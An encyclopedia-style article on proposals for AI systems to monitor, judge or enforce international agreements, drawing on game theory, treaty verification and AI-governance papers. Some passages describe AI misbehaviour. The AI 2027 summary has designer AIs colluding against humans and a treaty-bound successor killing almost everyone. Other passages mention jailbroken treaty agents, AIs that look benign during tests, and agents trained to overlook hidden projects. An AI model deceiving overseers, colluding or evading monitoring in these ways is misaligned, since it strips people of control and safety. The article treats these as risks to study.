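# AI systems as neutral enforcers of international agreements

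## The problem an enforcer is meant to solve

An AI enforcer is an AI system that the states bound by a treaty authorise to monitor compliance and, in stronger designs, to judge violations and impose consequences. Some writers propose such a system for agreements between rivals, such as an arms limit or a cap on AI development, because each side might accept a monitor that the other does not control. Their designs range from AI agents that refuse orders that would breach a treaty to an AI system with its own weapons. No known treaty gives an AI system this role. The arguments for and against it rest on these proposals, the record of existing treaty bodies, game theory and tests of current AI systems.

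A person who breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the court can call on the police to enforce its ruling. No police force has authority over states. When a government keeps a treaty it would rather break, its reasons are weaker. It may expect the other side to respond with a breach of its own (reciprocity). It may want other governments to believe its future promises (reputation), or fear that they will cut off trade or freeze its assets (sanctions).

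These pressures have some force. Wan, Tefera and colleagues write in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed and the United States, Russia and China did not, creates real reputational costs for anyone who uses the weapons. But they do not measure those costs, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions openly.

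Reciprocity cannot sustain an agreement when the first breach can leave the victim unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares states in that position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot, and the prospect of meeting again does not deter an attack, because a dead man cannot retaliate. An AI enforcer is a candidate for the role of sheriff.

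### The commitment problem

Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful, so two rational governments should always be able to find some settlement that both prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why they may still fail, one of which is private information. In 1904 the Japanese government knew more about the quality of its army than Russian leaders did, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and explaining its plan of attack might have ruined the plan. A monitor that could check such claims without revealing the plans would ease this problem.

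The other reason is the commitment problem, which arises when a shift in power would give a state reason to break its promises. A rising state may sincerely offer its rival good terms for the future, but the rival knows that the rising state can demand more once it is stronger.

An invented example shows how this can end in a war that neither side wants. States A and B are dividing a prize worth 20 this year and 100 next year. The winner of a war takes all that remains, and a war costs each side 10. If they fight this year, A has a 60% chance of winning. By next year B will have grown, and A's chance will have dropped to 20%.

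- War now gives A 0.6 × 120 − 10 = 62, and gives B 0.4 × 120 − 10 = 38.
- If A waits, it can get at most the whole 20 this year. Next year a war would bring it only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so B need concede only 10. Peace therefore gives A at most 30.

A attacks, and the war reduces the total the two sides share from 120 to 100. Any split of the 120 that gave A between 62 and 82 would have left both at least as well off as the war did, but they have no way to hold B to such a deal. Even the split that gives A only 62 requires B to hand over 42 next year and keep 58, when it could hand over 10 and keep 90. To enforce that split, an enforcer would have to credibly threaten B with a loss of more than 32.

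Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods with equal stakes. The declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight that states give to the next period relative to this one. Roughly, war occurs when the declining state expects to lose too much power relative to the cost of fighting. It attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

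Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, is more generous to the rising state and asks how much it could credibly promise. Next year B could secure 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less than 70, and the most it can credibly offer A is 30. Peace is then worth 50 to A, still less than the 62 A could secure by fighting now. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the growth in what the rising state can secure by force exceeds the bargaining surplus, meaning the total to be divided minus what both sides could secure by fighting now. In the example, what B can secure by force grows by 32, from 38 to 70, which exceeds the surplus of 120 − 100 = 20.

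The size and speed of the shift matter. If A's chance had fallen only to 55%, B would have had to concede 45 next year. Peace would then have been worth up to 65 to A, so A would have waited.

This argument is theoretical, and it treats each state as a single rational actor that knows the other's strength and motives. Fearon illustrates it with 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth making. Fearon doubts that the incentive to fight before Russia grew stronger caused the war on its own, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. He also notes that a rising state can reduce the problem without an enforcer by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating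 territorial gains.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. That conclusion depends on the forecast that superintelligence would shift power greatly and quickly. If it would, a cap on AI development is a natural response because it limits the shift. But the cap is also a promise, and each side has to believe that the other will continue to keep it.

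### Monitoring, judging and enforcing

An enforcer's job has three parts that treaties usually keep separate. Monitoring is gathering evidence of what states do. Judging is deciding whether their conduct broke the treaty, and it ends in a formal conclusion called a finding. Enforcing is imposing a consequence. Several international bodies already do some of this work.

| Body | Monitoring | Judging | Enforcing |
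|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and watches them with cameras and seals | Its board of member states can declare non-compliance | Can withdraw its own assistance and report the case to the Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged use of chemical weapons | Its member states decide, with reports from its staff | Can suspend a member's rights and refer the case to the United Nations |
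| International Court of Justice | None; it mostly relies on evidence from the disputing states | Issues binding rulings where states have accepted its jurisdiction | None; the winning state can turn to the Security Council |
| UN Security Council | Little of its own | Decides whether a situation threatens the peace | Can order sanctions and authorise force, which member states carry out |

States have been more willing to delegate monitoring to specialists than judgment or enforcement. Governments still mostly judge compliance themselves, except where they have agreed to go to court. Serious enforcement goes to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it.

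Many agreements lack even the first part. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, in a database at Uppsala University, and sorted them by level of oversight. The highest level lets an independent body check what states report. The next relies on self-reporting, and the one below that only lets parties raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. The count gives every agreement the same weight, so it shows how often states have signed limits without any means of checking them, not what share of the world's weapons goes unmonitored.

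States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues attribute the lack of oversight to political choice. If they are right, a better inspector, human or AI, would not by itself make governments willing to accept inspections.

### An example treaty

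In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft agreement to stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft and the reasons for it. The draft helps show what an enforcer would have to do, although it gives the three tasks to states and their officials, not to an AI.

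The central limits concern training, the process in which a developer runs enormous numbers of calculations to produce an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total measures the size of a training run. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives these thresholds:

- Training above 10²² FLOP requires a report, approval and monitoring.
- Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.
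- Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Clusters of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must sit in monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The upper limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the amount allowed. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Fixed thresholds would also become outdated. They cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets a technical body revise the thresholds.

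The Coalition Technical Body does most of the monitoring. It tracks chips and oversees the larger permitted training runs, which need on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The two governments also use their own intelligence services. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, judges whether a party has committed a violation and decides by unanimity. A party has five days to answer an inquiry. If the Council confirms a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. The states are then responsible for enforcement, and the draft allows them, as a last resort, to launch cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

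Unanimity makes the Council acceptable to both founders but also weakens it, because a finding against the United States or China would need that state's own vote unless it stood aside. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the draft leaves AI chips in existence and so may leave too short a breakout time. Breakout time is how long a party needs, once it stops complying, to gain a decisive advantage. A short one would allow the kind of large, rapid shift in power that produces war in Powell's model.

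### The unequal-compliance argument

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an AI arms control treaty would be worse than none because treaties bind states unequally. They expect American companies to mostly comply, since US courts and domestic law would enforce the treaty. In China, they say, the ruling party is above the law and would make sure that Chinese developers did not comply. They add that China would gain from any rule that slows everyone down, because it is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record in nuclear arms control.

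A neutral enforcer is meant to address the first of these points. It would take responsibility for compliance away from each party's domestic institutions, apply the same tests to an American and a Chinese data centre, and attach the same consequence to the same violation. The independence of a country's courts would then matter much less. This works only if the enforcer can monitor China as well as it can monitor the United States, and Dodge and Hochberg deny that anyone can verify limits on proprietary AI models.

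The claim about Beijing's intentions is a prediction from past conduct, since there is no AI treaty to test it on. In the Versailles case, as the same argument describes it, the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act, so better monitoring would have changed little. An enforcer that imposed consequences without waiting for a political decision might have made a difference, but governments would find that kind of enforcer the hardest to accept.

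A neutral enforcer would not resolve the second point. The leader would still lose its lead under an evenly enforced freeze, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own draft. The parties would have to settle this dispute over terms before they had an agreement to enforce.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits of this kind. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com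 staff, 2026), match closely, except that the American one uses "SI", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Both describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

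MIRI's suggested path to its treaty includes steps this small, such as setting up secure channels between senior officials well before any negotiation over verifiable limits on training. Bessent also named "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" as an aim. An AI system that gathered evidence for human officials could fit that aim, but one that issued findings or imposed penalties on its own authority would be much harder to reconcile with it.

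## Four designs, from treaty-bound agents to an armed enforcer

Designs for an AI enforcer differ mainly in how much power the parties would give up. An AI inspector and an AI judge fall between treaty-bound agents and an armed enforcer. The inspector would examine a rival's data centres and report, while the judge would issue findings that trigger penalties. Each design would respond differently if a government wanted to carry out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the example treaty's upper limit.

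### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes that states build a treaty into the AI agents that work for them. An AI agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries out a long task on its own. A treaty-following agent would obey its government except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. If an official told it to organise the 10²⁵ FLOP run, it would decline. It would not collect evidence for other governments or issue a finding.

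The agents that Maas and Olasunkanmi envision do economic, logistical, military and intelligence work, and their refusal to violate a treaty matters more as they take over more of this work. If a government ran all its cyber operations through such agents, it would have no quick way to launch an attack that the treaty forbade. This design takes away some of the means of breaking a treaty, rather than deterring violations with a penalty.

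Maas and Olasunkanmi hope the design would ease three obstacles to treaties on advanced AI. States dislike intrusive monitoring, agents might exploit loopholes in the text, and a state that leads in AI may promise to share the benefits and then change its mind. The last is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

But a treaty-following agent constrains only the state that deploys it. If Chinese engineers started the forbidden run by hand, or with agents not trained to follow the treaty, treaty-following agents in the United States would have no duty to look for it and no power to stop it. Each side would need to know that the other had installed genuine treaty-following agents, used them for everything important and kept no unrestricted copies. Maas and Olasunkanmi want international law to treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it. That would settle who is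 responsible for a breach, but someone would still have to detect the breach.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a similar idea, in which countries agree on rules for how their models behave, such as refusing to carry out a military first strike. They think a few years of research could probably make this work for models like those of 2024, but for the idea in general they estimate 1 to 100 years, with a question mark.

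One difficulty is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A model's owner normally tries to prevent them, but here the owner is a government that might want to cheat, so it could jailbreak its own agents. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could re-run parts of the training to check that the developer really used the agreed rules. They do not think current tests can confirm this, because the tests cannot establish how a model is inclined to behave.

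### An AI inspector that only reports

Scher and Thiergart also describe a "mutually trusted AI system" that would inspect a rival's AI without revealing its secrets. Testing a model thoroughly may require repeated experiments, further training and direct access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a government would be reluctant to show them to foreign officials. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two governments could jointly build an "evaluations bot" that works on the secret material and outputs only a non-sensitive result.

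They also discuss hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. With that hardware, an inspection might go as follows:

1. Both governments examine the bot and agree on its tests and on the form of its answer.
2. The inspected state loads the bot onto the secure hardware and gives it the model's weights and training records.
3. The bot runs its experiments and outputs the agreed answer, such as whether the model can perform a forbidden task.
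4. The operators delete the bot's working memory, and the weights stay where they were.

The last step gives the AI an advantage over human inspectors, who cannot forget what they have seen. But short answers can leak information if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

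The inspected state has to trust that the bot will not leak its secrets, and its rival has to trust that the bot saw the real model and that nobody tricked it. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such a system as medium and estimated in November 2024 that it would take one to four years to develop. They warned that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and that existing chips might not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

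An AI inspector could report that a run used 10²⁵ FLOP, but states would still decide how to respond. *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which is closely related to the example treaty, gives auditors a similar role. They work inside high-risk organisations, and an Executive Council receives their information in reports that keep as much of it confidential as possible.

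When a rule sets a numerical limit, the inspector's report almost decides the case. But the example treaty also restricts research into better training methods, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given project is covered. An inspector that reported a project as covered would already be acting as a judge.

### An AI judge with consequences agreed in advance

An AI judge would replace the Executive Council's unanimous vote in the example treaty. It would receive the inspector's evidence, the accused party's answer and the treaty text, then issue a finding. The treaty would already specify the consequence. For a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the party might have to close the data centre for a year and admit more inspectors. That obligation would take effect with the finding, and no government could veto it.

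One advantage of this arrangement is that governments would negotiate the penalties before they knew who would face them. But a mistake would be more dangerous, because a false report could lead straight to a penalty, whereas a council can ignore a report that looks wrong. The parties would have to trust the evidence, the judge's impartiality and its reading of the treaty (itself a hard problem).

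The judge would still depend on people to carry out the penalty. If a great power ignored the finding and refused to close its data centre, it would breach a second obligation, but the computers would keep running. Other states might also fail to impose the sanctions they had promised.

Nobody seems to have proposed an AI judge in detail. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss special bodies that could settle how agents should interpret a treaty, a narrower task than judging states. The case for an AI judge therefore rests on the known weakness of councils whose members can block a finding.

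### An armed enforcer

An armed enforcer would control weapons or other means of force. It could shut down the forbidden run directly, even if the government concerned objected.

The argument for an armed AI enforcer starts from the cost of military competition. Rival states would both gain if they could spend less on their armed forces, but a state that disarms has only its rival's promise not to take advantage. States have occasionally created an enforcer over themselves. The American states did so when they federated and gave a new federal government control of military power, although that did not prevent a civil war in 1861. Rival great powers have never trusted a global institution to that extent. Supporters of an armed AI enforcer think these powers might trust an AI system, because its builders could offer strong guarantees, which no human institution can, that it would follow a fixed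 set of rules indefinitely.

The argument has two conditions. AI systems must be able to construct such a deal, and humans must trust them enough to accept it.

A government probably could not block the deal just by forbidding its AI systems to bargain, since its leaders could still negotiate in person or use other systems. The state would have to bind itself in advance against making any deal.

AI systems with conflicting goals can still both prefer an agreement to war. Suppose two systems each want an indivisible prize worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The expected value of war is then 50 for the stronger side and 30 for the weaker. A lottery for the prize with the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so both prefer it, provided that something will hold the loser to the result. The lottery has no such advantage if each side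 cares only about its margin over the other. The stronger side's expected margin is 20 either way, so neither side gains by avoiding war. Supporters consider such goals far-fetched.

Verification is a more serious problem. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by inspecting its weights, and one side could secretly sabotage an enforcer that both had trained. Any method of checking for sabotage would itself need checking. Supporters reply that AI systems could inspect each other's weights and keep the enforcer's weights in joint custody. They add that the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative.

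In the invented example of states A and B from the previous section, war was worth 62 to A. Suppose a working enforcer would get A 72, but a sabotaged one would leave it with nothing. A should accept the deal if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below about 14%. If a faulty enforcer could do worse than leave A with nothing, for example by destroying the country, A could tolerate much less risk.

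On the second condition, supporters expect trust to grow as governments hand more of their military and economic work to AI. A leader would then already rely on the systems that recommend the deal, and might accept their advice whether or not it is sound.

One objection is that war may break out before anyone can build an enforcer. As AI raises the stakes, each side may find the risk of losing everything intolerable and attack. Supporters concede that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but they think higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate.

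The example of A and B supports the objection, at least when only the stakes rise. If next year's prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, an immediate war gives A 0.6 × 1,020 − 10 = 602. The best peace that B can credibly offer gives A 230, so war's advantage over peace grows from 12 in the original example to 372. A would wait only if war also became far more destructive, costing each side about 200 instead of 10. To answer the objection, supporters would have to show that AI will improve states' ability to make binding deals before it gives one of them a reason to attack.

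### Replacing both sides' AI with one bound by a treaty

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, describes a way to build an armed enforcer gradually. The United States and China would jointly design a new superintelligence, either to carry out a compromise between their interests or to always obey an agreed treaty. This system would then replace the AI systems each country was using.

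They acknowledge that the design step is impossible today but think it will be easy once researchers have solved alignment for superintelligence, the problem of making a system much smarter than humans reliably follow the intended goals. They argue that a method that made a superintelligence follow a behavior specification, like those AI companies already write for their models, would also make it follow a treaty.

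The replacement step is harder, because each side has to check that the other is making the change. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that defection would be very risky even partway through. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-bound AI, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

Suppose each side starts with 100 units of infrastructure, and its strength is proportional to what it controls. Once both have replaced 30 units with treaty-bound systems, a side that defects controls 70 units and faces 130, made up of its rival's 70 and all 60 treaty-bound units. If it cut the power to the treaty-bound systems on its own territory, it would still have only 70 against 100. Ordinary disarmament is more dangerous for the side that complies. If both sides promise to scrap 30 units and one secretly scraps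 none, the cheating side has 100 against 70. Under the replacement plan, a side that secretly replaces none has 100 against 100, because its rival's new systems still oppose a violator.

Data centres would also become harder to hide, because once treaty-bound AI ran most of a country's infrastructure, it would have to search for and expose any that the government had concealed.

The protection is weaker when the parties are unequal. In *AI 2027*'s other ending, the leading American company has five times the computing power of its Chinese rival. If strength followed the same ratio, the stronger side could defect and still have the advantage until the replacement was 40% complete. A secret flaw that made the new AI obey one side would be worse. Even if both sides started with 100 units, the favored side would have 130 against 70 when the replacement was 30% complete.

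The story includes a deal of this kind. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries and everyone else flourish. America replaces its old system on all its chips under international monitoring. But the American and Chinese AI systems that proposed the deal and designed Consensus-1 do not share their governments' goals, and they had already agreed to support each other against the humans. Consensus-1 inherits their goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

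This deal can fail even if neither government cheats, because the monitors can confirm that the new AI, Consensus-1, is running on the chips but cannot confirm its goals. The AIs that designed it knew how to build a successor that shared their own goals, but humans had not solved alignment, so the main condition for the treaty mechanism was missing. Consensus-1 may be neutral between the United States and China without being loyal to either.

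Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they describe its later stages as guesses about systems more capable than any human. The scenario explains how an enforcer could pass inspection and still be dangerous, but gives no evidence of how often that would happen.

In the other ending, diplomats in December 2027 consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. They agree on none of them, because neither side wants to look weak or fully trusts the technical checks.

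The team's policy proposals depend much less on trusting a superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal between the United States and China that would send all AI chips to secure data centres both countries could audit, and have inspectors check chip companies and factories. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the plan calls for a verified slowdown by the two countries, so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

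### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that AI might enforce limits on AI is older than today's chatbots. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how controls on AI would differ from those on nuclear weapons. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves very rapidly as systems design their own successors.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an intelligence explosion could expose all of them to an accident or to military domination by one power. But they expected AI agreements to be harder to enforce. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so verification would require extremely intrusive monitoring of researchers and hardware. A state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might also become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions.

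Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use them to enforce safety rules and slow further AI development. The winners of the race would then be the enforcers, rather than a neutral system that rivals had built together. Shulman and Armstrong also warned that an AI system could appear benevolent during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it was powerful. Consensus-1 is a fictional example of that danger.

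Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also considered treaties, though *Optimising society to constrain risk of war* describes the treatment as brief.

### The four designs compared

| Design | What it receives | What it may do | What it produces | What the parties must trust | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agents | Orders from their own government and the treaty text | Carry out orders or refuse them | Refusals | That the rival uses genuine agents for all important work and cannot override them | Maas and Olasunkanmi |
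| AI inspector | Secret models, code and records | Run agreed tests and report | A limited factual result | That it leaks nothing, sees the real material and resists tricks | Scher and Thiergart |
| AI judge | Evidence, the accused party's answer and the treaty text | Decide whether a party broke the treaty | A finding that triggers agreed measures | The evidence, the judge's reading of the treaty and its impartiality, and that states will carry out the measures | No detailed proposal known |
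| Armed enforcer | Evidence, the treaty or an agreed goal, and control of hard power | Compel a party to comply | Physical enforcement | All of the above except the states' cooperation, and that it will not misuse its power | *AI 2027* describes a mechanism but does not recommend it; Shulman and Armstrong suggested a version run by the leading powers |

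## How the enforcer would observe what states do

An AI inspector, an AI judge and an armed enforcer would all need the same kind of evidence. A party first declares what it has and what it is doing. The enforcer then compares that declaration with a separate record from satellites, cameras, meters or physical samples. If the two do not match, it asks for an explanation or for access to the site. Arms control inspectors have long worked roughly this way. AI development is harder to check because inspectors would have to account for computation, little of which can be photographed.

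### Counting nuclear weapons from space

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile, counted the bumps that its warheads made under a cover, and compared the number with the host's declaration. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and has opposed intrusive inspections. Three months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed an interim agreement that would keep its limits but check them from orbit. Each state would actively help the other's satellites, which they call "cooperative technical means". A check would go as follows:

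1. Each state declares the number, type and location of its launchers and warheads, and announces any changes.
2. The inspecting state names a missile silo and a short period of time, and the host opens the silo door while a satellite passes. The host could also uncover the front of the missile so that the satellite can photograph the warheads.
3. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, monitor air bases, and AI software counts the nuclear bombers. In clear weather, a sharper optical satellite reads codes painted on the aircraft, and analysts compare them with the declared locations.
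4. Radar also picks up vehicle tracks and tiny ground movements around warhead stores, and AI software alerts analysts to unusual activity. The host could lay metal chains across the access roads, since a passing truck would visibly displace them.
5. If something does not match, the inspecting state asks for clarification through a joint commission. It cannot send inspectors.

The AI software would only detect, classify, count and flag. People would decide what an anomaly meant.

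Satellites are good at revealing large build-ups. In 2021 open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in China, as Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky*. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department's arms control bureau still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. That judgment presumably also drew on secret intelligence, which a neutral enforcer might never receive.

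Small violations are easier to hide. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. If a satellite passed once a day at a time the monitored state could not predict, it would have a 50% chance of catching any one loading and less than a 0.1% chance of missing ten. But orbits are predictable, so the state could load its missiles between passes. Morić and Korda conclude that images would have to be taken more often than every 12 hours. Even a sharp image cannot show whether a warhead is real or a decoy, so counting warheads in images gives only an upper limit on the number of real ones. Morić and Korda use real satellite images to show what is visible from orbit, but the full procedure remains untested.

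### Accounting for computation

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem for AI in two. A verifier has to check that the computing a party declared was within the rules, and also that the party did no undeclared computing, either on known chips or in hidden data centres. A check on a known data centre might combine their methods like this:

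1. The operator declares how many chips it has and what jobs they ran.
2. Devices attached to the chips record their power use and the data passing between them.
3. The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs on secure computers that both sides trust, and adds up the computing time that the jobs needed.
4. If a re-run gives a different result, or the chips were busy for longer than the jobs can explain, the verifier has found an anomaly.
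5. The verifier asks for more records, interviews or a visit.

The adding-up step is called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 30 days they can perform about 10²⁴ operations, the example treaty's upper limit for a training run. If verified jobs account for 95% of that, the remainder is 5 × 10²² operations a month, and a secret run would need 20 months to reach the limit. Larger data centres need more complete accounts, because with 100,000 chips the same 5% gap would allow a run five times the limit in a single month.

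Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or layers. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, so one could make up for the failure of another.

| Layer | What it would show | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of each chip's activity | The most detailed view | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that the parties may not trust |
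| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Could fit existing chips | Analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
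| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files and reports from spies | May not need the other side's consent | Outsiders cannot easily check it |

The first three layers often depend on technology that nobody has yet built or tested against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers could start sooner, but they are not fully independent of one another, because a government that staffed a secret project with loyal people would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Intelligence gathering raises a separate problem for a neutral enforcer, because the evidence would come from one of the parties in the dispute.

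The layers also suit a looser treaty than the example. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed above, even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about four times as many operations as the example treaty allows.

Scher and Thiergart propose finding hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer can spread a training run across many small sites. If the factories' records showed a million chips and the parties had declared only 980,000, the enforcer would ask where the other 20,000 were.

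### Inspectors inside AI companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could use whole-lab inspections without waiting for new monitoring devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have physical access to the data centres and could read, but not alter, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already collect this material, and according to Choussat and Khoja most also record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

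AI systems would help by searching the logs. Suppose a company declares a small research run, but its engineers write messages about results that such a run could not have produced. An AI system could find the messages, compare them with the record of jobs and alert a human inspector, who would question the engineers and examine the machines. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could use either the company's own AI agents or a trusted outside system. Using the company's agents would be risky because the company could train them to overlook a hidden project.

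Whole-lab inspections could detect violations that a power meter would miss. A small experiment with better training methods, which the example treaty restricts, might use very little power. An inspector who reads the code and talks to the researchers is more likely to notice it.

The drawback is that each country would learn the other's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja think this would change little, since rivals can already obtain those secrets through hacking, bribery and employees who change jobs. Their argument depends on how easily secrets leak from the companies. A government that thought it could protect its secrets would believe it had much more to lose, and even a good spy rarely gets a complete set of records.

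### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes what it calls the transparency–security trade-off. Arms control needs transparency so that each party can detect cheating, but the information this reveals can also help a party win a war. To show that its bases hold no banned weapons, a state has to reveal where the bases are, and its rival can then target them. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted.

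Monitoring AI development raises the same problem. A list of data centres lets an enforcer count chips, but it would also help a rival plan sabotage. Logs that prove a training run stayed within the limit might help the rival copy the model.

An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would catch serious cheating while exposing secrets worth less to each state than the agreement. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a state, but adequate inspections would expose secrets worth 15. The state would refuse to sign even if it intended to comply. If a better monitoring tool cut the exposure to 5, the state would accept.

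Better monitoring technology can make a treaty either easier or harder to agree on. Satellites help because a rival can use them without permission and would collect the images with or without a treaty. A tool that requires the host's consent is more acceptable if the host can limit what it collects and confirm that the limit works. But proving that the limit works may require the inspecting state to reveal details of its equipment. An AI system that extracted more from each log and photograph would detect more violations, but could also expose more secrets. If a new technology makes violations easier to hide, inspectors need deeper access, which also puts more secrets at risk.

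### An AI inspector that releases only a verdict

The evaluations bot described in the previous section would limit this exposure by releasing only an agreed answer. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, set out a general design, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. An AI model takes the place of a trusted third party, and the system around it has three main protections:

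- The parties limit the inputs and outputs. They agree in advance on the model, the question, the material it will receive and the answers it may give, and a filter blocks any other output.
- They control the flow of information. They fix how data can enter and leave the system, and each party can check that the system follows those rules.
- The system has no memory. Like the evaluations bot, it erases everything after each use, for instance by cutting the power.

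In one proposed example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data safely. They agree on a question, and an AI model examines the company's code and database. The model can answer only YES or NO. For a treaty, the question could be whether any training run in a company's records exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

Shumailov and colleagues also argue that a model without memory or outside data could not identify the party whose records it was examining, and so could not discriminate against it. Such anonymity would be hard to achieve between two great powers, since the language of the records alone could reveal their origin.

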